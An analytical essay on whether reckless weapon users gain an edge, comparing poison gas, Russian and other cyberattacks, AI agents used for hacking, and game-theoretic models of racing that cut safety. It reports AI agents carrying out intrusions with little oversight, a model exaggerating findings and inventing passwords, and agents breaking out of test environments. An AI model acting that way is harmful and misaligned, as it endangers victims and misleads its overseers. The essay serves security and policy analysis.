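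Even the better records may overstate gas casualties. A 1926 American army study concluded that most of the soldiers the United States had recorded as gas casualties were malingering. Meselson estimates that gas caused about 3% of all casualties on the Western Front.

### Why did armies mostly stop using it?

After 1918 most governments expected gas in the next big war. Diplomats tried to prevent that with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons. The protocol has no inspections or penalties and allows countries to make and store gas. About 30 countries also reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans possession. It has 193 member states and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons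 (OPCW).

Armies had largely avoided gas for decades before that second treaty, using it in only a few of the 200 or so wars between 1918 and 1990. Scholars offer three main explanations.

One reason is that gas does little for a modern army. In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, the historian Devereaux (2020) draws on Stephen Biddle's idea of the "modern system", in which forces survive by dispersing and hiding, and attack by moving faster than the enemy can respond. Lingering gas gets in the way of their own advance. Protection against gas is also cheap. Devereaux prices an American gas mask at about $270 and a protective suit at somewhat less, whereas no armour a soldier can carry will stop a large bomb.

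Meselson writes that a mask, suit, gloves and boots give essentially complete protection against every known agent. In hot weather the suit can cause heat exhaustion, so gas can still slow an army down. But in field exercises in cool or temperate weather, trained troops accomplished their missions nearly as well in full protection as without it.

The American colonel Weekly ranked fear of retaliation above every other restraint on using gas. He wrote that since the First World War nobody had used gas on a country that could credibly retaliate with its own.

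The remaining explanation is a moral taboo, and the political scientist Richard Price is its best-known advocate. On this view, governments have come to see gas as illegitimate in a way that other weapons are not, even ones that kill more people. Devereaux objects that the United States and Russia agreed to destroy their gas but have refused to ban landmines and cluster bombs, which their armies want. If they had given up gas for moral reasons, he would expect them to give up some useful weapons too.

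### The Second World War as a test

The three explanations predict different behaviour. A strong taboo should protect weak enemies as well as strong ones, while fear of retaliation should protect only those who can retaliate. If armies decide by usefulness, they would use gas only on people without masks.

Japan's conduct is strong evidence against the idea that a taboo prevented the use of gas. Friedrich and colleagues report allegations that Japan used chemical weapons in China on as many as 2,091 occasions, with between about 37,000 and 80,000 casualties. It used them very little against American troops, though it did use toxic smoke twice on Guadalcanal in January 1943, probably on the initiative of desperate local units. Italy had already used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, despite having ratified the Geneva Protocol, and Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers.

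It is harder to tell whether Japan was deterred by the threat of retaliation or by American masks. Hideki Tojo, the wartime prime minister, told interrogators that America's industrial capacity had made gas too dangerous for Japan to use. He was about to stand trial and lied about other parts of the gas programme, but his army did pull its gas munitions back from the front in 1944 to keep isolated units from provoking retaliation. Chinese troops, however, could not retaliate and had little protection. According to a Japanese army publication of 1939, their masks were poor and many soldiers had none. American troops had both gas and masks, so either could explain why Japan did not use gas against them.

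British planning in 1944 is ambiguous in the same way. While German flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill, now prime minister, told his staff to work out whether using gas would be worthwhile. He said he would use it if Britain's survival was at stake or if it would shorten the war by a year, and mocked the "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists" who objected. Meselson quotes Churchill's planners as concluding that gas was unlikely to do better than high explosive. Weekly says they mainly feared starting a gas war across Europe. The taboo evidently did not influence Churchill, though his insult suggests it influenced some of his officers.

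Germany had a much bigger lead in chemical weapons in 1944 than at any time in the First World War. Its chemists had discovered nerve agents, which are far deadlier than mustard gas, and a factory had been making them since 1942. The Allies found out only in April 1945. But Hitler's advisers believed that Britain and America were similarly armed, so the German government had no reason to act on a lead it didn't know it had. Hermann Ochsner, who commanded the German chemical troops, told British interrogators that the army had thought gas less useful than other munitions.

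The best evidence for the taboo comes from the last months of the war against Japan. With Germany defeated, the United States no longer had to worry about gas attacks on European cities, and Japan could do little to retaliate. The head of the American chemical service had argued since 1943 that gas would work well against dug-in Japanese troops. But when George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using it in the invasion of Japan, he was refused on "moral and policy grounds". Doubts about whether gas would work and fear of retaliation don't explain that refusal very well.

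Other factors may also have kept the United States from using gas in the Pacific. It had never prepared properly for a gas war there, and Moon (1996), in *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, also argues that its policy depended heavily on its allies. Any moral objection applied narrowly, since the United States then dropped two atomic bombs.

Generals seldom asked for gas, seemingly because they doubted it would be useful. Fear of retaliation was another reason to refuse when someone did ask. The taboo may have tipped one decision in 1945, but it stopped none of the governments determined to use gas on people who could not retaliate.

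### Iraq against Iran

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and used gas extensively from 1983 until the war ended in 1988. After its attempt at a fast, mobile war failed, it turned to mustard gas and nerve agents to stop massed Iranian infantry, and later to clear the way for its own attacks. Iran says it treated 60,000 soldiers for exposure.

Analysts disagree about how much this achieved. Weekly wrote at the end of the war that chemical weapons had been "quite effective" in every recent use. Two years later Meselson called their effect on the war's outcome minor. Gas caused a very small share of Iran's battle casualties, and Iraq had other large advantages. Iran had executed or dismissed thousands of experienced officers after its revolution and was running out of weapons and spare parts. Its military spending more than halved between 1984 and 1987, while Iraq's held steady.

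Meselson has the better evidence, though casualty counts may understate the effect of gas on badly trained volunteers who had no masks and expected to be gassed. If gas helped Iraq hold a line that would otherwise have broken, that was a considerable gain, even though the war ended in stalemate.

Iraq faced few consequences at the time for using gas. In March 1988 its forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed up to 5,000 people. The United States, which was hostile to Iran, criticized the attack only mildly, and some American officials suggested that Iran might be to blame. Whatever advantage Iraq had gained did not help it against a stronger opponent. In 1991 a well-equipped coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army in weeks, and Iraq did not use gas against the coalition.

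### Syria's government against its opponents

Syria is the strongest counterexample. Researchers have counted at least 336 chemical attacks in its civil war. *Beyond Obama's Red Lines* (2019), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, attributes 98% of them to President Bashar al-Assad's forces. It calls his chemical weapons a "game-changer" and says his planners treated them as ordinary battlefield weapons, which intelligence agencies had not expected.

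Devereaux explains that gas suited Assad's army because it was short of soldiers and modern bombs, and the war consisted largely of long sieges. Gas frightened civilians who had no masks and nowhere to go, so his forces could put pressure on a district without storming it. Gas did not have to be very effective to improve on the alternative, which was often a barrel full of explosives and scrap metal.

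Foreign governments tried to stop Assad from using chemical weapons. In August 2013 his forces killed over 1,000 people with the nerve agent sarin in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then accepted a Russian proposal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stocks. The attacks continued, many of them with chlorine. Air strikes came later, but CSIS's *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat* judges that they hurt Assad less than the chemical attacks had helped him. Each strike responded only to the latest attack. If fifty small attacks each bring a small benefit and only one draws a response, that response has to outweigh the combined benefit of all fifty.

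Assad's use of gas looks like it brought a lasting edge. His government survived for about twelve years after its first reported gas attacks, and the victims never acquired good protection or any means of retaliating. Gas didn't help the government when rebels took Damascus in December 2024 and it fell. It is impossible to say how much of those twelve years the government owed to gas, because Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed fighters were also keeping it in power.

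Assad's advantage came from his willingness to use gas on people who could not defend themselves, which other governments would not do. He did not gain by being first, since gas weapons were already a century old. A careful actor would not have removed his advantage by matching his technology, but masks, shelters or a foreign power willing to intervene on a larger scale might have.

### Irritants in Ukraine

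In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. It also accused Russia of using tear gas as a weapon, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids even though police may use it. The OPCW later found tear gas in samples that Ukraine had supplied from the front. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

According to the State Department, Russia probably wanted to force soldiers out of fortified positions. The United States used tear gas in much the same way in Vietnam. Meselson points out that tear gas has rarely replaced lethal weapons in war. Armies use it to make the enemy easier to kill with other weapons, because a soldier who leaves a dugout when he can't breathe is exposed to artillery and drones.

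Russia's gain from using irritants in Ukraine is probably local and brief. It depends on catching soldiers without a working mask, and there is no sign that irritants have moved the front by themselves. Russia has still been able to use them against a capable army, so good equipment does not entirely prevent the use of gas. Ukraine can issue masks, but its soldiers cannot wear them all day.

With that qualification, attackers since 1918 have tended to use gas on weaker opponents. Meselson found that in every case up to 1990, the forces attacked with gas had initially lacked masks. The journalist Zach Dorfman, in Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018), noticed that the weaker a people was, the more likely a state was to use gas on it. A government fighting such people can benefit for years from tolerating indiscriminate harm. But Germany was fighting enemies with factories and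 laboratories, and it lost most of its advantage from chlorine in two months.

### Where the comparison with autonomous AI fails

Between 1915 and 1918 armies got better at aiming poison gas, mostly by firing it in shells instead of relying on the wind, but it still harmed whoever breathed it, and Germany could not have changed that by using chlorine more often. Software can be much better a year after its first use. An army that fields a drone with a poor recognition model in spring can install a better one on the same drone in autumn. A reckless first user might therefore end up with a weapon it controls well, if it records its mistakes and wants to correct them.

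Gas also stopped getting deadlier. Meselson reports that chemists had screened hundreds of thousands of substances since 1915, yet the newest American chemical shells in 1990 released a nerve agent almost 50 years old. Defenders could rely on the same basic equipment because every agent has to reach the lungs, eyes or skin. No single piece of equipment gives comparable protection against autonomous drones, so defenders have to keep changing their countermeasures.

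For these reasons, armies are unlikely to lose interest in autonomous weapons as they did in gas. Devereaux thinks great powers ban weapons only once they have little use for them, and that gas would come back if somebody found an agent that defeated protective suits. Autonomous drones already carry ordinary explosives and, unlike gas, can destroy vehicles. Strong armies want them as much as weak ones do.

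But not all software can be improved after release. The owner of a drone fleet can update the drones still in the warehouse, but the author of a program that copies itself between computers may have no way to reach the copies. Any mistakes in the program then spread with it, much as chlorine spread once the cylinders were open.

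## Do cyberattackers gain by giving up control?

A program that copies itself can reach far more victims than attackers could target one at a time, which might make the loss of control worthwhile. Russia released such a program, NotPetya, against Ukraine in 2017. Of five major Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, it was the only one with a measurable effect on the economy. But it did not change Ukraine's foreign policy, and it spread to 65 countries, including Russia.

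Criminals have more to gain from such attacks than governments do, because they can make money from almost any victim. AI agents are now speeding up the work of both, but people still choose the targets in most of the known groups that use them.

### The subversive trilemma

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Maschmeyer argues that cyberattacks work much like traditional subversion, in which spies enter an institution and turn it against its owners. Hackers secretly exploit flaws in computers that someone else built and runs. They rely on the victim's own machines to do the damage, so the attack fails if the victim finds and removes them in time.

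Such attackers want speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly they produce an effect after starting work. Intensity is how many targets the attack hurts and how badly it hurts each one. Control covers both the system they have entered and the effects they produce through it.

Maschmeyer argues that, other things being equal, improving a cyberattack's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. Hackers who hurry have less time to study a system, so they make mistakes and can do less with it. If they spread into more systems, they are more likely to be discovered and to cause effects they didn't plan. More control requires longer preparation, fewer targets or both. He calls this a trilemma because an attacker can maximise at most two of the three, and concludes that most cyberattacks are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to shift the balance of power.

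Maschmeyer measures control by whether the victim discovers the attack early, whether the attack produces its intended effect, how quickly the victim can undo it, and how much collateral damage it causes. An attacker indifferent to bystanders can ignore collateral damage but cares about the other three as much as any other attacker. Indifference therefore saves only the time the attacker would otherwise have spent protecting bystanders.

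### Five Russian operations

Maschmeyer tested the theory on Ukraine because he expected attackers to have an unusually easy time there. Russia is a leading cyber power with a reputation for taking risks, its spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many Ukrainian plants used Russian technology. Investigators attribute four of the five operations to Sandworm, a hacking group in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU was probably behind the other one too.

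| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Control |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Election commission, May 2014 | 2–3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours; the election went ahead | Hackers overlooked the backups, which staff used to restore the system |
| Power grid, December 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people affected by a six-hour power cut | Companies switched to manual operation; they had noticed the intrusion months earlier but not acted |
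| Power grid, December 2016 | 31 months | Power cut in Kyiv for 75 minutes | An attempt at lasting damage failed because of a basic error by the hackers |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | 6 months | Data destroyed on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine | Spread far beyond Ukraine |
| BadRabbit, October 2017 | 12 months | About 200 victims, with reversible damage | Did not spread by itself; little collateral damage |

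Maschmeyer found that only NotPetya measurably shifted the balance of power. It was quick and very widespread, and the attackers lost control of it, as the trilemma predicts. BadRabbit used much of the same code with more restraint and achieved almost nothing.

The preparation times are weaker evidence than they look. The 31 months for the second grid attack include the 19 months spent on the first. The second attack was more ambitious but took only 12 additional months, because Sandworm had already learned how power stations work. Maschmeyer also dates the start of work on BadRabbit to about September 2016, three months before work on NotPetya began. If BadRabbit's extra safeguards were a response to NotPetya's mistakes, Sandworm added them in the four months between the two attacks. The six-month difference in the table is therefore a poor measure of how much preparation time control adds.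 Maschmeyer acknowledges that none of the five cases tested his prediction that greater speed by itself reduces both intensity and control.

The grid attacks show how little time attackers can save by being indifferent to civilian harm. Sandworm was willing to cut off civilians' electricity in December, but it still needed 19 months to cause a six-hour outage. It spent most of that time learning to operate the equipment, which it would have had to do however much it cared about the people affected.

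### NotPetya

Sandworm began work on NotPetya in December 2016 by adapting existing malware. By May 2017 it had broken into the servers of Intellect Services, the Ukrainian company that makes M.E.Doc, a popular accounting program. On 22 June the hackers sent M.E.Doc users NotPetya disguised as a routine update, and on 27 June they activated it. NotPetya copied itself from each infected computer across the connected network without waiting for instructions, then destroyed the data on the machines it reached. Victims saw a ransom demand, but paying could not recover their data because no decryption key existed.

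The update went only to M.E.Doc's customers, so the hackers had some control over where the attack began, but none over where it spread from there. A company with an office in Ukraine could pass the infection to its computers on other continents, and the Danish shipping company Maersk was among the victims. A researcher at the security company ESET concluded that the hackers had underestimated how far NotPetya could spread.

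Estimates of the damage are rough. The figure of 500,000 computers in Ukraine comes from an anonymous security specialist who based it on the large companies he had helped to recover. The most quoted worldwide estimate, more than $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to Wired. Bossert compared the attack to using a nuclear bomb for a small tactical victory. The US Justice Department later put the combined losses of three victims, a Pennsylvania hospital network, a FedEx subsidiary and a drug manufacturer, at nearly $1 billion.

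Maschmeyer puts Ukraine's loss at about 0.5% of GDP in 2017, but he cites a Ukrainian article published 11 days after the attack, so this was an early estimate. Ukraine's economy was worth about $110 billion that year, which makes the loss roughly $550 million, or about a twentieth of the White House's worldwide figure. Lost GDP and companies' losses are different measures, but if both estimates are roughly right, most of the damage fell outside Ukraine, Russia's target.

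Some of NotPetya's damage fell on Russia, including the state-owned oil company Rosneft, as some of Britain's gas had fallen on British troops at Loos. That makes it harder to believe that Russia spread the program abroad on purpose to frighten foreign companies out of Ukraine, as some analysts do. Sandworm's next attack, BadRabbit, also suggests that NotPetya's spread abroad was an accident. BadRabbit spread only when people clicked on a fake update, and Sandworm made the damage reversible. Even so, about 65% of its victims were in Russia, so the smaller attack was not necessarily more accurate. ESET thought the visible infections were a decoy for simultaneous attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure.

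The United States was slow to punish Russia. It sanctioned the GRU's leaders in March 2018, nearly nine months after the attack, in a package that also covered interference in the 2016 American election. In October 2020 it indicted six GRU officers. Maschmeyer considers these penalties significant. They seem small compared with the damage, since the officers are unlikely to be tried in an American court unless they leave Russia, and the United States might have sanctioned their superiors over the election anyway.

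Russia's gains were also small. It wanted to keep Ukraine from moving towards the West, but Ukraine's association agreement with the European Union came into full force on 1 September 2017, two months after NotPetya. There is no sign that Russia timed the attack to support a military or diplomatic move. Sandworm could not simply repeat it, because investigators now knew how the group had got in. In the Lawfare article *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate*, Maschmeyer (2022) took Russia's full-scale invasion as evidence that its campaign of subversion, including cyberattacks, had failed.

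Russia did time one attack carefully. As the invasion began in February 2022, hackers disabled equipment that connected customers to the satellite company Viasat, whose service the Ukrainian military used. A senior Ukrainian official, Victor Zhora, spoke of a "huge loss of communications", but a source in Ukraine told Maschmeyer there was no evidence that the attack had affected military operations. It also cut off wind-farm operators across Europe from the software that monitored their turbines. If Zhora is right, Russia gained a brief advantage when it mattered most, but its army did much worse than expected in the following weeks.

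### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Like NotPetya, it could copy itself, but its developers built in limits. Analysts found that it caused physical damage only where it detected the particular industrial equipment used at the plant, and that it was set to stop spreading after a certain date.

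Stuxnet took two to five years to develop, according to Maschmeyer, four to ten times as long as NotPetya. It still escaped from Natanz. In June 2010 an antivirus company found it on computers in Belarus, which led to its exposure. But the copies that escaped did little harm, because its developers had limited its effects as well as trying to limit its spread.

The difference in development time reflects the difficulty of the task more than restraint. Stuxnet's developers had to make specialised machinery fail without alerting the engineers who watched it, which is much harder than erasing office computers. Sandworm needed 19 months to cause a brief power cut, though it made no comparable effort to spare outsiders. Restraint also helped the Stuxnet operation. If the program had broken equipment in other factories, somebody would probably have found it sooner, and Iran could have removed it.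 Leaving out the limits might have saved the developers some months, but it would have put the whole operation at risk.

### Healey's objections

Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has worked on cyber policy in the White House, thinks the trilemma is real but that Maschmeyer gets its scope wrong. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”* (2022), he points out that bomber commanders in the Second World War also had to balance speed, scale and control, so the trade-off does not prove that cyberattacks are subversion. Maschmeyer replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that hackers who lose secrecy usually lose the weapon as well, whereas a bomb is just as destructive if the enemy sees it coming.

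Healey would add secrecy as a fourth quantity that attackers can trade away. His example is Hafnium, a group of Chinese hackers who broke into more than 30,000 email servers in 2021 with little attempt to hide. Maschmeyer answers that the group began with quiet, small-scale spying and expanded only after a security company had exposed it. If he is right about the sequence, the case shows that hackers are most tempted to give up restraint once defenders know about a flaw and are about to fix it. Waiting then gains the hackers nothing, so they may as well use the flaw on everyone they can reach.

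Healey raises the most important objection here, that attacks on many victims at once may be far more useful than attacks on single targets. He notes that the two most successful operations Maschmeyer discusses, NotPetya and Viasat, were both of this kind. Maschmeyer agrees that such attacks can be enormous but denies that this makes them useful, because the bigger the attack, the greater the risk of losing control. He asks what a government would gain by shutting down the whole internet, and how it would avoid hurting itself as much as its rival.

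Maschmeyer's argument is the stronger one when attackers want to disrupt something, but spying is different. In the SolarWinds campaign, Russian intelligence gained access to 18,000 organisations through one software supplier and exploited only a little over a hundred of them, so its wide reach did not stop it from choosing its victims. Maschmeyer reasonably says his theory does not cover espionage, but the trilemma therefore gives little guidance about a large share of what state hackers do.

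Healey also suspects that cyberattacks have looked weak because governments were holding back, and that a state fighting for its survival would take more risks. The war in Ukraine has partly tested this. In 2022, Sandworm tried again to cut off Ukraine's electricity, adapting its code from 2016. Defenders found the intrusion before it had any effect. Russia had little reason for restraint by then, but its hackers' hurry mostly made them easier to catch. Healey's remaining point, that many small attacks could add up, is harder to test. Maschmeyer doubts it for Ukraine because the earlier operations achieved so little individually.

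### Do AI agents loosen the trade-off?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. There is good reason to think that agents could extend attackers' reach without reducing their control. NotPetya followed the same instructions on every computer, whether it belonged to a Ukrainian bank or an American hospital. An agent can examine and identify each system it enters, so an attacker could in principle tell it to leave hospitals alone, or to touch nothing outside one ministry.

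Maschmeyer foresaw some of this in 2021, when he thought AI might improve attackers' control over large operations but would also help defenders find intruders. Healey countered that new technology has often favoured attackers, and that only a handful of organisations could afford defences built on AI. Maschmeyer replied that AI may change how much control attackers lose by moving faster, or how much scale they lose by keeping control, but is unlikely to remove the trade-off.

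The first detailed evidence came from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second. Only a handful of the attempts succeeded.

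The hackers still picked the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding which data to take. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Human approval therefore added little time for this group. Even a ten-minute review after one hour's work adds only a sixth to the total, provided that the reviewer is at the keyboard.

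The reviews were also necessary because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work. A group that skipped the reviews would have acted on false information, wasting effort and perhaps revealing itself. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this problem is probably smaller now.

By 2026, attackers of every kind were using agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of them, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. In one case, Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or its drone industry. Their agents checked whether security software detected the group's tools and, if it did, rebuilt them until they went undetected. Hackers normally lose weeks or months of work when their tools are discovered,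 so automated rebuilding weakens one of the main constraints in Maschmeyer's theory.

Agents also save time on research. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. The group's automated research found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous attackers now differ from the rest in how well they organise the AI's work rather than in technical skill.

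Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models and chose these cases because they were unusual, so they are weak evidence about the average attack. The company also sells AI for cyber defence, which gives it a reason to stress the threat. Still, the trend is consistent with what others have found.

Some attackers have given up more control. In July 2026, suspected Chinese hackers used freely available AI models against Taiwan's government, in what CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* calls the first publicly known case of its kind. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents took control of 85 government accounts in four days and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They also moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least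 seven energy companies. Dream, the Israeli company that investigated, found that the system had corrected its own mistakes and adapted as it went. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the incident.

Spies might want access to a nuclear safety agency to steal its records, but an AI agent that broke something there could turn the theft into an international crisis. Whoever was running the Taiwan operation accepted some risk of that in return for speed.

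In another case, an agent chose its own targets after a single instruction from a person. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) draws on a complete log of the session. The agent gave up on one product because too few installations looked vulnerable, then looked for a more promising one. Ordinary good security settings stopped it. The operator did not have to choose victims, but the agent tried whatever looked easiest.

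In all of these cases the attackers mainly wanted access or information. None tried to cause lasting physical damage to a chosen piece of infrastructure, which Sandworm attempted in 2016. An agent that steals the wrong file wastes a few minutes, but one that misreads a control system may ruin years of preparation or cause a blackout in the wrong country. AI companies' own agents have broken out of test environments and attacked outside systems, so an attacker cannot assume that an agent will stay where it is told. Agents have clearly made theft and spying faster and larger in scale, but whether they also make precise sabotage easier remains largely untested.

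### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

A company such as Anthropic can ban attackers from its models, but nobody can ban them from an open-weight model, which users run on their own computers. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones therefore helps determine how long cautious companies can keep a dangerous capability from attackers.

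In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had reported a somewhat shorter lag that summer, using older models. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

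These figures do not show that the gap widened between the summer and October, because the two organisations used different tests, and results depend a good deal on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models Z.ai compared it with at finding known flaws, but trailed two of them at turning flaws into working attacks. A gap in months also does not measure how much better the leader is. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured, and a model from just before such a jump may be only a few months old but far weaker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the best open-weight model at its release.

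Attackers who use open-weight models get fewer refusals and lower prices. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with a closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which did not get as far.

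The gap gives a head start to whoever has access to the best closed models. If their developers let defenders use them first, defenders have roughly half a year to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model of similar ability. That is enough time for a company that updates its software every week, but a hospital that has not replaced its computers in ten years will probably be just as exposed at the end of it. Defenders' repairs can also help attackers. In another study from October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

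The gap does not protect anyone from attackers who misuse a closed model before its owner catches them, as the Chinese group did in 2025. It also gives no attacker a lasting lead over the others. Anthropic found that the methods it had described in a state-sponsored campaign in November 2025 had spread by the following summer to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by free software that automates much of the work.

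### Criminals and states

Criminals who steal data for ransom can make money from almost any organisation, so they gain more victims to extort if their software or agents stray from the intended target into its customers' systems. One group linked to the ShinyHunters collective broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. Using AI agents for nearly all the work, the group also collected more than 2,100 access tokens, which work like temporary passwords, from over 40 organisations in 34 hours.

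A government that wants to disable an air-defence network on the morning of an attack may need several particular systems to go down together, which makes a low success rate a much bigger problem for it than for a criminal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds against 5% of the systems it tries. A criminal who sends agents against 1,000 companies can expect 50 successes. A government that needs to disable three particular systems has a chance of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about one in 8,000, if the attempts are independent. Better agents would help the government a lot, but perhaps not enough. At a 50% success rate, the criminal can expect to break into 500 companies, while the government still fails seven times out of eight.

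Giving up control lets an attacker make more attempts, which helps only if one victim is as good as another. That is usually true of ransom attacks and often of spying, where access to any of several ministries may be useful. It is rarely true of military sabotage, which has to affect the right system at the right time.

Collateral damage can also backfire on criminals. In 2021 a ransomware gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut its pipeline, causing shortages at petrol stations. The attack drew so much attention from the US government that within about a week the gang announced it was shutting down. Most gangs never cause harm on that scale, and gangs in countries that refuse to extradite them have little to fear from complaints abroad.

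Some governments have aims that are almost as easy to achieve as a criminal's. If Russia wanted only to hurt Ukraine's economy in general, NotPetya did that in six months, far faster than Sandworm's work on the power grid. Only blowback would still deter such a government, and that risk depends on how much its own economy relies on the same software and networks as its target. NotPetya also destroyed some Russian companies' data. North Korea would have had much less to lose because it connects very few of its computers to the internet.

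## When does cutting safety win a technology race?

Blowback can restrain even an attacker that doesn't care about its victims, because the attacker suffers that part of the harm itself. Much the same is true in economists' and game theorists' mathematical models of technology races. In most of them, a team gains by cutting safety when the winner takes a large prize, the finish is near and the harm falls mainly on other people. It no longer gains if it stands to lose enough itself, and it gains less if rivals can soon share the prize.

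The teams in these models are imaginary and have simple aims. Researchers can use the models to help identify the conditions that matter, but not to estimate how likely a real company or army is to win.

### How much does each team mind losing?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds. If the project fails, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

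The teams may also dislike each other more than ordinary competitors do. The model represents this dislike with a number called enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the difference in skill between the best and worst possible teams. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level. But the team also makes its own victory more dangerous. With *n* equal teams, it wins one time in *n*, so the added danger lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when the safety level is μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1.

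The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when μ = 1, the value at which dropping all safety is worth as much as the largest possible difference in skill.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
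| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

As one would expect, more teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in this model. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' skill. When everyone's skill is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so it takes more risk the closer its nearest rival is.

Enmity depends partly on how much the loser misses out on. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the race model with a promise by every firm to give away part of its winnings. If the firms pledge half and value the chosen causes as much as their own profits, enmity halves. For two teams with public skills, that lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. If the firms consider the donations worthless, the pledge changes nothing.

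In the original model, no team gets ahead by being reckless. All the teams cut safety, and once each knows its own skill, the most skilled team still wins. This result depends on every team having the same enmity toward its rivals and losing the same amount in a disaster, so it cannot show what happens when a careful team races a reckless one.

### Two thresholds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which two teams, safe or unsafe, must complete a fixed number of steps. A safe team completes one step per round, and an unsafe team completes *s* steps, where *s* > 1. The first team to finish takes the prize, and teams that tie split it. An unsafe team has probability *p* of losing everything it has gained.

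The teams also earn a little each round, and safe teams pay for their precautions, but these amounts hardly matter if the final prize is large enough. That leaves three kinds of race. We can compare them by dividing each team's winnings by the number of rounds it needed, on a scale where winning the whole prize at the safe team's pace counts as 1.

- Two safe teams tie and get 1/2 each.
- Two unsafe teams also tie, but they finish *s* times sooner and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*, so each gets (1 − *p*)*s*/2.
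- If an unsafe team meets a safe one, the unsafe team gets (1 − *p*)*s* and the safe team gets nothing.

When *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, the teams are better off if all of them are safe, because 1/2 is then greater than (1 − *p*)*s*/2.

Suppose that half the teams in a large population are safe and half are unsafe, and that teams tend to imitate whoever does better. Each team meets both types equally often, so a safe team gets (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4 on average, while an unsafe team gets ((1 − *p*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*s*/2)/2 = 3(1 − *p*)*s*/4. Safe teams do better, and safe behaviour tends to spread, only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

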